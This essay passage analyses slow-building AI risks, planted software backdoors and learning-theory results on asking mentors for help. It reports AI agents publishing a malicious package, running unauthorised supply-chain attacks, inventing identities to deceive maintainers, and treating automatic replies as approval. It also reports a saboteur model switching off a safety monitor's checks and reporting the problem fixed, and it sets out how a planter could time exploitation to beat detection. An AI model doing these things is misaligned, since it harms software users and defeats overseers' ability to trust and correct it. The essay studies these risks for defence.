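Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), separates decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and loss of trust weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse. This resembles a threshold case, except that the final shock can be an ordinary misfortune that no AI caused.

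*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their societies without a sudden shock or an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over people's work, the pressure to serve them weakens. Those who gain economically can then use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which weakens that pressure further. Each company or government may see the danger and still continue, because stopping alone would mean losing to the others. In the end, people have too little influence left to regain what they lost.

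These accounts fail the test for different reasons. In Christiano's first scenario the feedback is false, so F could be decades. People could see most of Kasirzadeh's smaller harms as they happen, but they would have to add them up to see the danger. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who may know what is happening but can't respond, so the problem is R.

The time a correction takes, R, may also grow. Suppose the point of no return is 20 years away and a correction started now would take two years. If R stayed the same, people could wait until year 18 to start. If each year of growing dependence on AI added six months to R, they would have to start by year 12, even though the danger would look no closer.

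#### Would people notice and correct course?

One objection is that societies have dealt with slow harms before. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987, soon enough that the layer is now slowly recovering. Slow harms also give people many chances to act, and those who lose their jobs or get bad medical care have good reason to complain. Even the 2026 incidents partly support the objection, since one company's disclosure led another to search its own records within two days.

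Christiano would reply that people notice problems through measurements and reports, and that these become unreliable in his first scenario. The scientists who measured ozone had instruments that nobody had optimised to show good news. Kulveit and colleagues would add that governments could restrict the gases because they still had power over the companies that made them. Past corrections are therefore weak evidence that people could correct a process that removes their means of correcting it.

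The objection seems strong for harms whose victims can see them and still have political influence. It is weaker for harms that improve the official figures or make their victims less necessary. None of the three accounts establishes how likely its outcome is, and nobody knows P for any of them, so people can't wait until the evidence is conclusive. They can do at least three things in the meantime, but each can mislead them.

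### Early indicators

An early indicator is something people can measure long before the harm itself, such as salt in a coastal well. It is useful only if it changes while there is still time to respond and keeps changing as the danger grows.

AI companies have had trouble with the second requirement. They test models for signs of dangerous abilities, but once a model passes nearly all the tests, a more capable one scores about the same. Anthropic said in its August report that this made it less confident about its unreleased Model 2 than it had been in earlier assessments, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February assessment of automated research had already come to rely mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. A survey that small can't rule out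 much, because even if all 16 people said a model couldn't do some job, as many as 17% of similar staff might still think it could.

Replacement indicators can leave more room for scores to rise. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes one that tests whether a model can find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's staff have solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks 85% would mark a model able to replace its research staff. But Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, below the older Mythos Preview's 54.8%, so a difference of a few points may be weak evidence of which model is more capable.

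An indicator can also miss the very problem people fear. Anthropic says that its pre-release audits of its models did not reveal misalignment as severe as the hacking incidents did. It has since added a test with the same kind of faulty setup, which should catch a repeat but may be less useful against a different failure.

When a warning indicator stays silent, how much that should reassure people depends on how likely it was to sound if there were a problem. Suppose the chance of a serious hidden problem is 10%, and the indicator gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. If it detects 80% of real problems, silence lowers the chance to about 2.4%. If it detects only 20%, the chance is still 9%. A designer who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell how much silence lowers the risk.

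Anthropic's risk threshold for automated research is AI doubling the pace of progress. The August report, as quoted by thezvi, describes this as "a potential early warning" of much faster growth, on the order of a thousandfold or more within a year. Since people would need months of data to be sure that progress had doubled, they might have little time left to respond.

Companies can also redefine what counts as a warning. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people making them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that the company's models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. thezvi accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to loosen a rule but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially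 when a model is about to cross the threshold. Thresholds are set in advance so that the decision isn't left to people who are in a hurry to release something.

### Predicted outcomes

Developers can also train a system on what people expect to happen, instead of waiting for the outcome. Christiano's fallback for facts that emerge only years later was similar. For the wells, engineers could get feedback in minutes by simulating the aquifer and scoring each pumping plan by its predicted salt level after ten years.

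Errors in the predictions, however, do not average out. In the example of a million decisions, each able to lose a millionth of everything at stake (ρ), waiting 1,000 decisions for true feedback gave a bound of about 3%. Immediate feedback would give about 0.1%, but predictions that mislead the training by 1% of ρ on every decision can add a loss of 1% of everything at stake. Prediction is better than waiting as long as this bias stays below about 3% of ρ. Above that, the company would do better to wait if the losses are recoverable. If they aren't, true feedback may never arrive in time, and even a poor prediction can be better than none.

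A system that searches for the best predicted outcome will tend to choose options whose predictions are too optimistic. Suppose 100 pumping plans are equally good, and the simulation's estimates of their value are typically off by $1 million in either direction. The highest estimate will then be about $2.5 million too high. Searching more plans increases this error. An AI might even discover that the simulation ignores a layer of porous rock, and then pump there without limit.

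People can correct a simulation by comparing it with what really happens, but then they again have to wait ten years for each result, and they will have only a few to learn from. Checking short-term predictions, such as next month's water levels, helps, but a simulation can be right about those and wrong about the salt. Correcting simulations of harms to a whole society is even harder, because the people who judge the predictions may depend on AI systems to make them.

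### Slower rollout

The third response is to use the AI less until feedback arrives. If the builder with the bad concrete had let the AI choose the mix for 10 houses a year instead of 200, the builder would have 40 faulty houses after four years, not 800. The builder would also still employ people who know how to choose a mix, so it could go back to doing that without the AI.

This works for the houses because the concrete cracks after four years however many houses the builder puts up. It doesn't work for the wells, because slower overpumping delays the damage and the warning by the same factor. If the AI overpumps at a quarter of the rate and the damage adds up evenly, the aquifer lasts 72 months instead of 18. But the salt also moves at a quarter of the speed, so it reaches the measuring points after 96 months instead of 24, which is still too late.

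It would help to test the AI at full intensity on one small, separate aquifer. The AI might ruin that aquifer, but the company would find out after two years and could protect the rest. Using the gentle version everywhere is the worse choice here, though a cautious designer might well prefer it.

A small trial can make a system look safe when it isn't, because some harms appear only at scale. In Christiano's second scenario, the disaster comes from thousands of automated companies failing together, and a trial with one company could show only the nuisance of a single failure. A trial can also be too short. If a harm takes two years to appear, a first year without problems is no evidence that the system won't cause it, but managers could easily treat that year as a reason to expand.

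Waiting two years would also cost the water company $24 million if the AI would save it $1 million a month. A 5% chance of losing an aquifer worth $582 million is an expected loss of about $29 million, so the delay is worthwhile only if the trial would reliably reveal the problem. If the trial would reveal it only half the time, the expected benefit falls below $15 million, and the company would do better to spend its money on a sensor.

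A company that waits may also fall behind competitors that don't. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, while Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly. One analyst told Axios that this could let Anthropic get ahead. Slowing one developer may therefore do little to delay harms that build up across a society.

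While the builder waits for feedback, it can also lose the option of going back to its engineers. If it keeps them on the payroll but gives them no mixes to choose for four years, they may no longer be able to do the job when the first house cracks. To prevent this, the builder would have to keep giving them some of the work, even in years when the AI seems to do it better.

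## Software vulnerabilities planted now and exploited later

A flaw that an AI hides in a program does no harm until someone exploits it. Before then, people can still find and remove it, which builders can't do with a flaw in concrete that has set.

A planted vulnerability shares features with both one-off catastrophes and diffuse failures. Planting it takes one action or a few, so a random audit of the AI's code changes will probably miss it. But the flaw stays in the program, so reviewers who miss it in March can search again in June with better tools. Each search is another chance to catch it, much as each bad action is another chance to catch a diffuse failure.

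The usual remedies, reviewing every code change and searching for flaws later, are not enough. A reviewer may not recognise a well-made flaw, because it looks like an ordinary mistake or is split between two pieces of code that each look harmless. A later search has to find the flaw before an attacker uses it, but a dormant flaw usually causes no problems that would prompt anyone to search.

### A race between discovery and exploitation

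Suppose defenders find the flaw at a constant rate λ and somebody exploits it at a constant rate μ. Both times then follow exponential distributions, with averages 1/λ and 1/μ. The defenders win if they find the flaw at some time t and nobody has exploited it by then. Adding up over all t gives

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) · e^(−μt) dt = λ/(λ + μ).

If attackers take one year on average to exploit a planted vulnerability and defenders take four to discover it, the exploitation rate μ is 1 a year, the discovery rate λ is 0.25, and the defenders find it first 20% of the time. If the defenders need only three months on average, λ is 4 and they find it first 80% of the time. To find it first 90% of the time, they would have to be nine times as fast as the attackers.

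Checking changes before merging them still helps. If the check stops half of all planted flaws, the chance of avoiding exploitation rises from 20% to 60% with slow discovery and from 80% to 90% with fast discovery. The 60% and 90% figures are a little too high, because the flaws that get past the check are probably also harder to find later.

In the formula, the attack comes at a random time, but whoever planted the flaw can choose when to exploit it. If the attack comes at a fixed time s after the flaw is planted, the chance that defenders have already found the flaw is 1 − e^(−λs).

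| Planter strikes after | Found in time, if discovery takes 4 years on average | Found in time, if discovery takes 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 28% |
| 3 months | 6% | 63% |
| 1 year | 22% | 98% |
| 4 years | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Finding a planted flaw quickly is an excellent defence if the AI planted it for a successor that won't exist for another year, but a poor one if the AI can exploit it next month. An AI that notices defenders getting close to the flaw could also exploit it early.

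The formula also leaves out the time after discovery, when each copy of the program stays vulnerable until its owner installs the fix. If defenders win 80% of the time, the owner of a given machine takes a month on average to install fixes, and attacks stay as rare as before, the machine's chance of escaping attack falls only to about 74%. But publishing a fix shows other attackers where the flaw was. If they now attack after a month on average, the chance falls to 40%. Even with these faster attacks, it would be about 77% if the owner installed fixes within a day on average.

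### How long flaws survive

The four-year figure comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), in which Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues studied 5,914 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. They used each project's version history to estimate when a flaw entered the code, and checked the method on 1,171 flaws whose origin was already on record. Flaws lasted an average of 1,501 days before somebody fixed them, and the median was 1,078 days.

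The averages varied widely between projects. The last column below puts them into the race, again with exploitation after one year on average.

| Project | Average lifetime of a flaw | Chance that discovery comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the code behind the Chrome browser) | 758 days | 33% |
| Firefox | 1,339 days | 21% |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 days | 17% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 2,602 days | 12% |
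| Tcpdump (a tool for inspecting network traffic) | 3,169 days | 10% |
| All flaws | 1,501 days | 20% |

An exponential distribution fits these lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data and gives the race formula some empirical support. The fit also implies that a flaw that has survived for five years is about as likely to be found in the next year as a new one. Age alone is therefore weak evidence that code is free of flaws.

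Planted flaws would probably stay hidden for longer than these numbers imply. The numbers cover only flaws that somebody eventually found, so including any that remain hidden would lengthen the average. Nearly all of the flaws found were also presumably accidents, which nobody was trying to hide.

There is also little sign that the problem was easing. The average age of flaws when developers fixed them rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that projects were adding flaws at least about as fast as they removed them. Shi, Zou and colleagues, however, found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that both projects became less vulnerable with age. But they also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

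#### The xz Utils backdoor

As far as anyone knows, humans were behind the best-known planted vulnerability. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz Utils, a small compression program included in most versions of Linux. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked volunteer who ran the project to share control. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer, able to approve other people's changes and publish new versions. On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have let whoever controlled it take over many of the machines running xz Utils.

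Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to his test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz Utils and announced the backdoor on March 29, before it had reached most production systems.

The person who planted the flaw had spent more than two years gaining trust, but it came to light after 34 days. If planted flaws were found at the average rate for accidental ones, the chance of catching one that quickly would be about 2%. Perhaps this one was unusually easy to notice because it slowed things down, or perhaps Freund was lucky. We can't tell which from one case, especially since nobody can count undiscovered backdoors.

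The case also shows why guarding only against the final action is not enough. Much of the attacker's work consisted of ordinary, useful contributions and requests to a tired volunteer. By the time the attacker added the backdoor, they had become the person best placed to reject it.

### Faster searches in 2026

Automated tools have disappointed before. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, came into wide use for open-source software around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzers to shorten the lifetimes of memory-related flaws, their natural target, but found no noticeable effect in Linux.

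AI models look more promising. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's models on real attack tasks against current software and hardware, with no planted flaw or intended attack route. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to gain full control of it.

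UK AISI's hardest test so far is a simulated company network called Zero Energy, built with no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

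The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was responding to alarms, and a misconfigured router gave the attackers a better starting position than UK AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users.

None of these results gives a value for λ, because an attacker needs only one usable route into a system, while defenders want to find every flaw. But at that price, defenders could probably afford to search often. Suppose a project has a model search its code every week, and each search has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. The project would then take ten weeks on average to find the flaw. If an attacker waits a year on average before exploiting it, the project would find it first about 84% of the time. At $168 per search, a year of weekly searches would cost less than $9,000.

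This assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the flaw. A model that has missed a flaw nine times may well be unable to detect it. If half of all flaws are undetectable to the model and people find those at the old four-year rate, the overall figure drops from 84% to about 52%. An AI that plants flaws would presumably choose undetectable ones, which would return the figure to 20%.

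### Tests of AI systems that plant flaws

Developers have been testing whether models can plant vulnerabilities in code since at least 2024. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes a game in which one model, the attacker, tried to slip bugs past a second model that reviewed its work. The attacker won only if several serious bugs stayed in the code for two simulated weeks without looking suspicious enough to trigger further inspection. It won about 10% of games when the reviewer was Claude 3 Opus and about 1% when the reviewer was the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

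The result was reassuring at the time because Anthropic had set the rules to the attacker's advantage. It is very weak evidence about today's models, and two weeks is a short time for a flaw to survive, since about 99% of ordinary flaws would last that long at the average rate in the open-source projects.

#### Auditing the author

Overseers can also examine a code-writing AI before it has planted any vulnerabilities. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor then tested the models in about 700 kinds of situation, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who did not know which models were the saboteurs, had two hours to identify them.

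He identified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur. One piece of evidence came from a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It stopped the crashes by switching off the monitor's checks, then reported the problem as fixed. In real use, a change like that could go unnoticed until the monitor was needed.

On its own, the automated auditor caught only one of the three. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but those flags were lost when it averaged its scores over thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Averaging is a poor way to find a few deliberate acts, although it measures diffuse failures well.

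These saboteurs were fairly easy to detect, since nobody had trained them to hide. Some even wrote down their intentions. Asked to complete a sentence about its next deployment, one wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors, though Bowman did not find this example during the audit. A model that recognised the audit and behaved well during it might pass.

#### Simulated attacks on open-source projects

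A supply-chain attack harms its victims through software they trust, as the xz Utils backdoor would have done. UK AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out such attacks without authorisation during a hacking exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The whole environment was simulated, and the classifiers that normally block such activity were off.

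Some of Astra's methods resembled those of Jia Tan and the accounts that helped him. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Projects that rely on volunteer code reviewers therefore have to guard against deception in the discussion of a change as well as in the change itself.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside the list.

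These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's own. OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The tests used different tasks, so both sets of results could be right. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is more skilled. But UK AISI found that Astra attempted a wider range of unauthorised activity at a higher rate, so skill is probably not the whole explanation, though the completed attacks matter more to an overseer than the reason for them.

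UK AISI's main worry about its test is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The institute still thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

#### Attempts in the real world

During tests in July, UK AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations. The 122 runs, with seven models, produced 19 unauthorised actions. OpenAI says two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, creating a GitHub account and approaching the maintainer of an open-source project, according to a passage Willison quotes from the institute's technical paper. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm.

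In one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reports that fifteen real systems ran the package, all within an hour. One was a security company's malware scanner. PyPI's automated defences then removed the package, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. Meanwhile, the model had used credentials from one of the fifteen systems to get into a security company's database.

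This package shows how quickly a flaw can be exploited, although it was hardly dormant. If exploitation takes an hour on average, defenders need to find the package within 15 minutes on average to catch it before it is exploited 80% of the time. Only an automated check can do that, and a check before publication would be better still.

In a later assessment, Anthropic moves away from its view that these were mainly operational failures. It says Mythos 5 behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence to favour continuing. The model kept describing the internet as simulated, but it went on attacking when researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise, so an AI can deliberately plant malicious code without any long-term plan against people.

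In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic replayed the original records through its monitors, its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

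### Does better discovery favour defenders?

A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report considers the danger of code backdoors that help future misaligned models. The model that plants a backdoor would not need to communicate with the one that later exploits it, because the later model could find the backdoor by being better at searching. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every Zero Energy run, but its successor broke into the same network.

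If outsiders find and use the flaw at rate ν, the defenders win with probability λ/(λ + μ + ν). In the table, the planter still strikes after a year on average, and better models speed up defenders and outsiders by the same factor.

| How fast outsiders search, compared with defenders | Defenders win, if they take 4 years on average | Defenders win, if they take 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
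| Outsiders can't use the flaw | 20% | 80% |
| Half as fast | 18% | 57% |
| Equally fast | 17% | 44% |
| Twice as fast | 14% | 31% |

Better discovery helps the defenders in every row, because the planter already knows where the flaw is and better search tools don't make the planter faster. But the gain is much smaller when outsiders search well. If outsiders are as fast as the defenders, no improvement that both share can raise the defenders' chance above 50%.

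No planter is waiting to exploit an accidental flaw, so μ is zero and the chance is λ/(λ + ν). Making both sides 16 times as fast brings the result sooner but leaves this chance unchanged. Better search is therefore a stronger defence against planted flaws than against accidental ones, provided the planter hasn't chosen a flaw the search can't detect.

Waiting also has a disadvantage for the planter, which has to hide the flaw from every model that will search the code before the attack, including models that don't exist yet. Suppose discovery starts at a rate that would take four years on average to find the flaw, but the rate doubles every year. The doubling raises the chance of finding the flaw within one year only from 22% to 30%, but it raises the chance within four years from 63% to more than 99%. These increases depend on somebody searching the old code again with each new model.

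Defenders do best when they can search before anyone can attack. If a company keeps its code private and searches it for three months before release, at the fast rate in the table, it finds 63% of flaws before they can do any harm. If outsiders then search equally fast, the defenders' overall chance of finding a flaw first rises from 44% to about 80%. A three-month delay is expensive, but the company could shorten it by running more searches at once. AI developers can create a similar head start by giving defenders access to a new model first and by blocking its use for attacks. OpenAI says its safeguards must stop malicious people from using Astra to attack critical systems through previously unknown flaws.

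Finding vulnerabilities before attackers do helps little if people don't install the fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. It also advised them to disconnect old systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor properly. The centre's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But on old equipment that nobody updates, μ and ν still apply after defenders have found the flaw, so better discovery could easily make the equipment's owners worse off.

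### When it matters whether a flaw was deliberate

AI systems also write a lot of insecure code by accident. An overseer who only has to decide whether to repair the code doesn't need to know whether a flaw was deliberate, since the same fix removes it either way.

The timing of the overseer's decision about what else to check matters a great deal. Suppose an AI has planted five flaws and will attack, after a year on average, using whichever ones are left. People who treat each flaw as an accident and repair it separately have to find all five before then, but they have to find only one if they recognise it as deliberate and immediately replace everything that AI wrote.

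| Average time to find a given flaw | All removed before the attack, if people repair flaws one at a time | All removed before the attack, if the first leads them to replace everything |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.8% | 56% |
| 3 months | 59% | 95% |

Replacing the code works even if nobody finds the other four flaws. However, it requires a record of which AI wrote what, and someone has to start keeping it before anyone suspects a problem. Besides withdrawing the AI, the overseer would have to recheck code the AI had reviewed, since it may have approved flaws as well as written them.

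No company could respond this way to every serious bug. If it finds 200 a year and one of them is deliberate, it would rewrite its software 199 times for nothing. It needs evidence of intent, and the flaw itself may provide some. According to researchers who analysed the xz Utils backdoor, only someone with a secret key could use it. That kept rival attackers out (the first row of the earlier table), but no programmer adds a key requirement like that by mistake. A planter who wants a flaw to pass for a mistake has to make it look accidental, and then outsiders may be able to use it too.

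An AI's behaviour around a change can be better evidence of intent than the code. A programmer who made an honest mistake has no reason to invent supporters or attack an accurate review. If an AI does either, the overseer should treat the flaw as deliberate until an investigation shows otherwise. Without such evidence, a reasonable compromise is to fix the flaw and have a different model search the AI's other work on the most sensitive parts of the program.

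## Learning from advice instead of mistakes

If a builder's engineers know how to mix concrete, the AI that chooses the mix can ask one of them and learn from the answer, instead of waiting four years for a bad mix to crack. But if it has to ask about every house, the builder might as well let the engineer choose. Learning theorists have therefore studied whether an AI can avoid irreversible errors while asking for help less and less often.

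### Why ordinary guarantees need recoverable errors

Theorists measure a learner's regret, the gap between what it achieves and what some reference, such as the best fixed rule, would have achieved. The usual guarantee is that regret per decision shrinks towards zero. Most methods achieve this by trying every option and keeping what works, so the learner has to survive every option. Theorists usually assume that it will. For example, they may reset the environment after each attempt, or assume that the learner can always get back to where it was.

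*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why some assumption is necessary. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so no learning method can do better than guess. Some definitions of regret hide this problem because they compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell counts as successful, since every action there is equally bad.

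### Multiplying the chances of safety

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, changes the objective. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, assuming none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs,

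μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

and the agent tries to make this as large as possible.

A small risk in each round can add up to a large risk over many rounds. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of staying safe in each round, its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 1,000, it needs about a 99.999% chance of staying safe in each.

An ordinary regret guarantee is far too weak to ensure survival. If total regret grows like √T over T rounds, it can reach 1,000 after a million rounds, which allows an average risk of 0.1% per round. Even that small risk leaves the agent with practically no chance of surviving all million rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total added risk, not just the average, to approach zero as T grows.

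The agent never observes the payoffs, because people normally find out whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. It can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. A good method should bring both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor towards zero.

The agent also needs a way to apply advice to new situations. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that if the mentor's action was right in situation x′, using it in situation x is worse than the right action there by at most L times the distance between x and x′. L measures how quickly advice gets worse as situations become less alike.

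### When occasional advice isn't enough

Even with this assumption, any method whose share of queries falls to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1 in the general case. This means the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

The proof divides the possible situations into sections and chooses the right action in each section independently, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 queries and L = 1. The agent can ask about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Local generalization limits the risk of catastrophe from each wrong action to at most 0.005%, and the average is half that, but over so many errors the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about one in 77,000.

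### When it is enough

The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a method could learn if errors were recoverable. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated on a few points. Both dimensions measure how many unrelated patterns of answers the class can produce. The 10,000 sections show what goes wrong without such a limit, since the proof can keep adding sections as T grows.

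The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of policies that disagreed with the answer. Before it follows a policy's proposed action, it checks whether the mentor has chosen that action in a very similar situation, and asks the mentor if not.

Learning the policy limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the cost of each. Suppose one number is enough to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about T^(1/3) mistakes, and each adds a risk of about T^(−2/3):

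| Rounds | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% |

The agent makes more mistakes over a billion rounds but runs less total risk, because a longer horizon makes the algorithm require a closer match before the agent acts alone.

### Environments with no way back

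In that model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and the theory compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. The 2025 extension covers agents that also have to do useful work and whose actions determine the situations they meet later. The agent and the mentor start in the same place, each follows its own path, and the environment never resets, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows in every later round.

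Plaut and colleagues prove that the reward lost per round and the share of queries can still both approach zero. Local generalization now means that if the agent borrows the mentor's action from a similar situation, each possible next situation must be about as likely as if the mentor had acted. They start with an ordinary learner that gets feedback every round and modify it to learn from random queries alone. They then add the rule about unfamiliar situations so that it avoids catastrophe.

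The last step shows, without changing the algorithm, that any method with this guarantee also earns nearly the mentor's reward. The proof splits the lost reward into what the agent loses by getting into worse situations than the mentor and what it loses by acting worse than the mentor would in the situations it reaches. Since the agent never sees payoffs, its guarantee holds for every allowed payoff function at once, including one in which straying from the mentor's path is the catastrophe. If the guarantee limits the total added risk to 1%, the agent loses at most about 1% of the greatest possible reward.

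The bounds on the share of queries and the share of reward lost shrink more slowly when more features are needed to describe a situation. With n features, both bounds shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Features (n) | Bound after 1 million rounds | Bound after 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 18% | 7% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

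A coding agent's situation surely has more than 100 relevant features. The bounds describe the worst case, and a collection of earlier examples could spare the mentor many questions, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation and a nearly perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

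A mentor may be too expensive, or unavailable when the agent needs one. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can only abstain or commit, which means following a policy it already has. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The agent sees the result, with some noise, only when it commits.

An agent needs some caution, because a method that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution can't help if every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose the agent has a million rounds, and committing earns 1 per round in one possible world but loses about a million per round in another. A single attempt loses about a million in the bad world, while never trying forgoes a million in the good one.

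The positive result assumes that situations come independently from one fixed distribution, that similar situations give similar rewards, and that the policy does well in the most familiar situation. The algorithm sets a trusted region of radius ln T around that situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small boxes and commits in each box until the results show that committing there does harm on average. Regret per round approaches zero because mistakes inside the region do limited harm, and situations outside it become rarer as the region grows.

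With a million rounds and L = 1, the radius is about 14, so the worst mistake wipes out the gains from roughly 14 excellent rounds. With ten million rounds, the radius is about 16. An agent that will be used for longer is therefore allowed to try more dangerous things, which makes sense only if later gains can compensate for the damage. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable over every horizon, so the result doesn't cover permanent damage such as a ruined aquifer.

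Abstaining also has to be safe. An AI that advises on concrete can leave the decision to an engineer, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

### Can the mentor give the right advice?

With advice, the builder doesn't have to wait for feedback, but advice can't help the water company. Its staff don't know how much pumping is too much, so if they mentored the AI, they would teach it to repeat their mistake. An AI that abstains without a mentor wouldn't help either, because it would have to learn from results that arrive too late to save the aquifer.

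The agent is also only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor. A mentor who makes an average of one catastrophic error per million answers has about a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds without one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest not using AI for high-stakes work unless there is a mentor who is almost always safe.

The assumption about similar situations is less plausible for joint failures. The code that receives a user's input may look just like code the mentor approved last month, but be unsafe only because of what the AI wrote elsewhere. The theory still applies if the description of the situation includes the whole history, but that increases n and therefore the number of questions. For medium-stakes errors, the designer still has to compare the effort of getting each answer with the harm it prevents.

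### Do agents ask when they should?

In the theorems, the agent asks because its algorithm makes it ask. Today's AI agents mostly decide for themselves, and they often decide badly.

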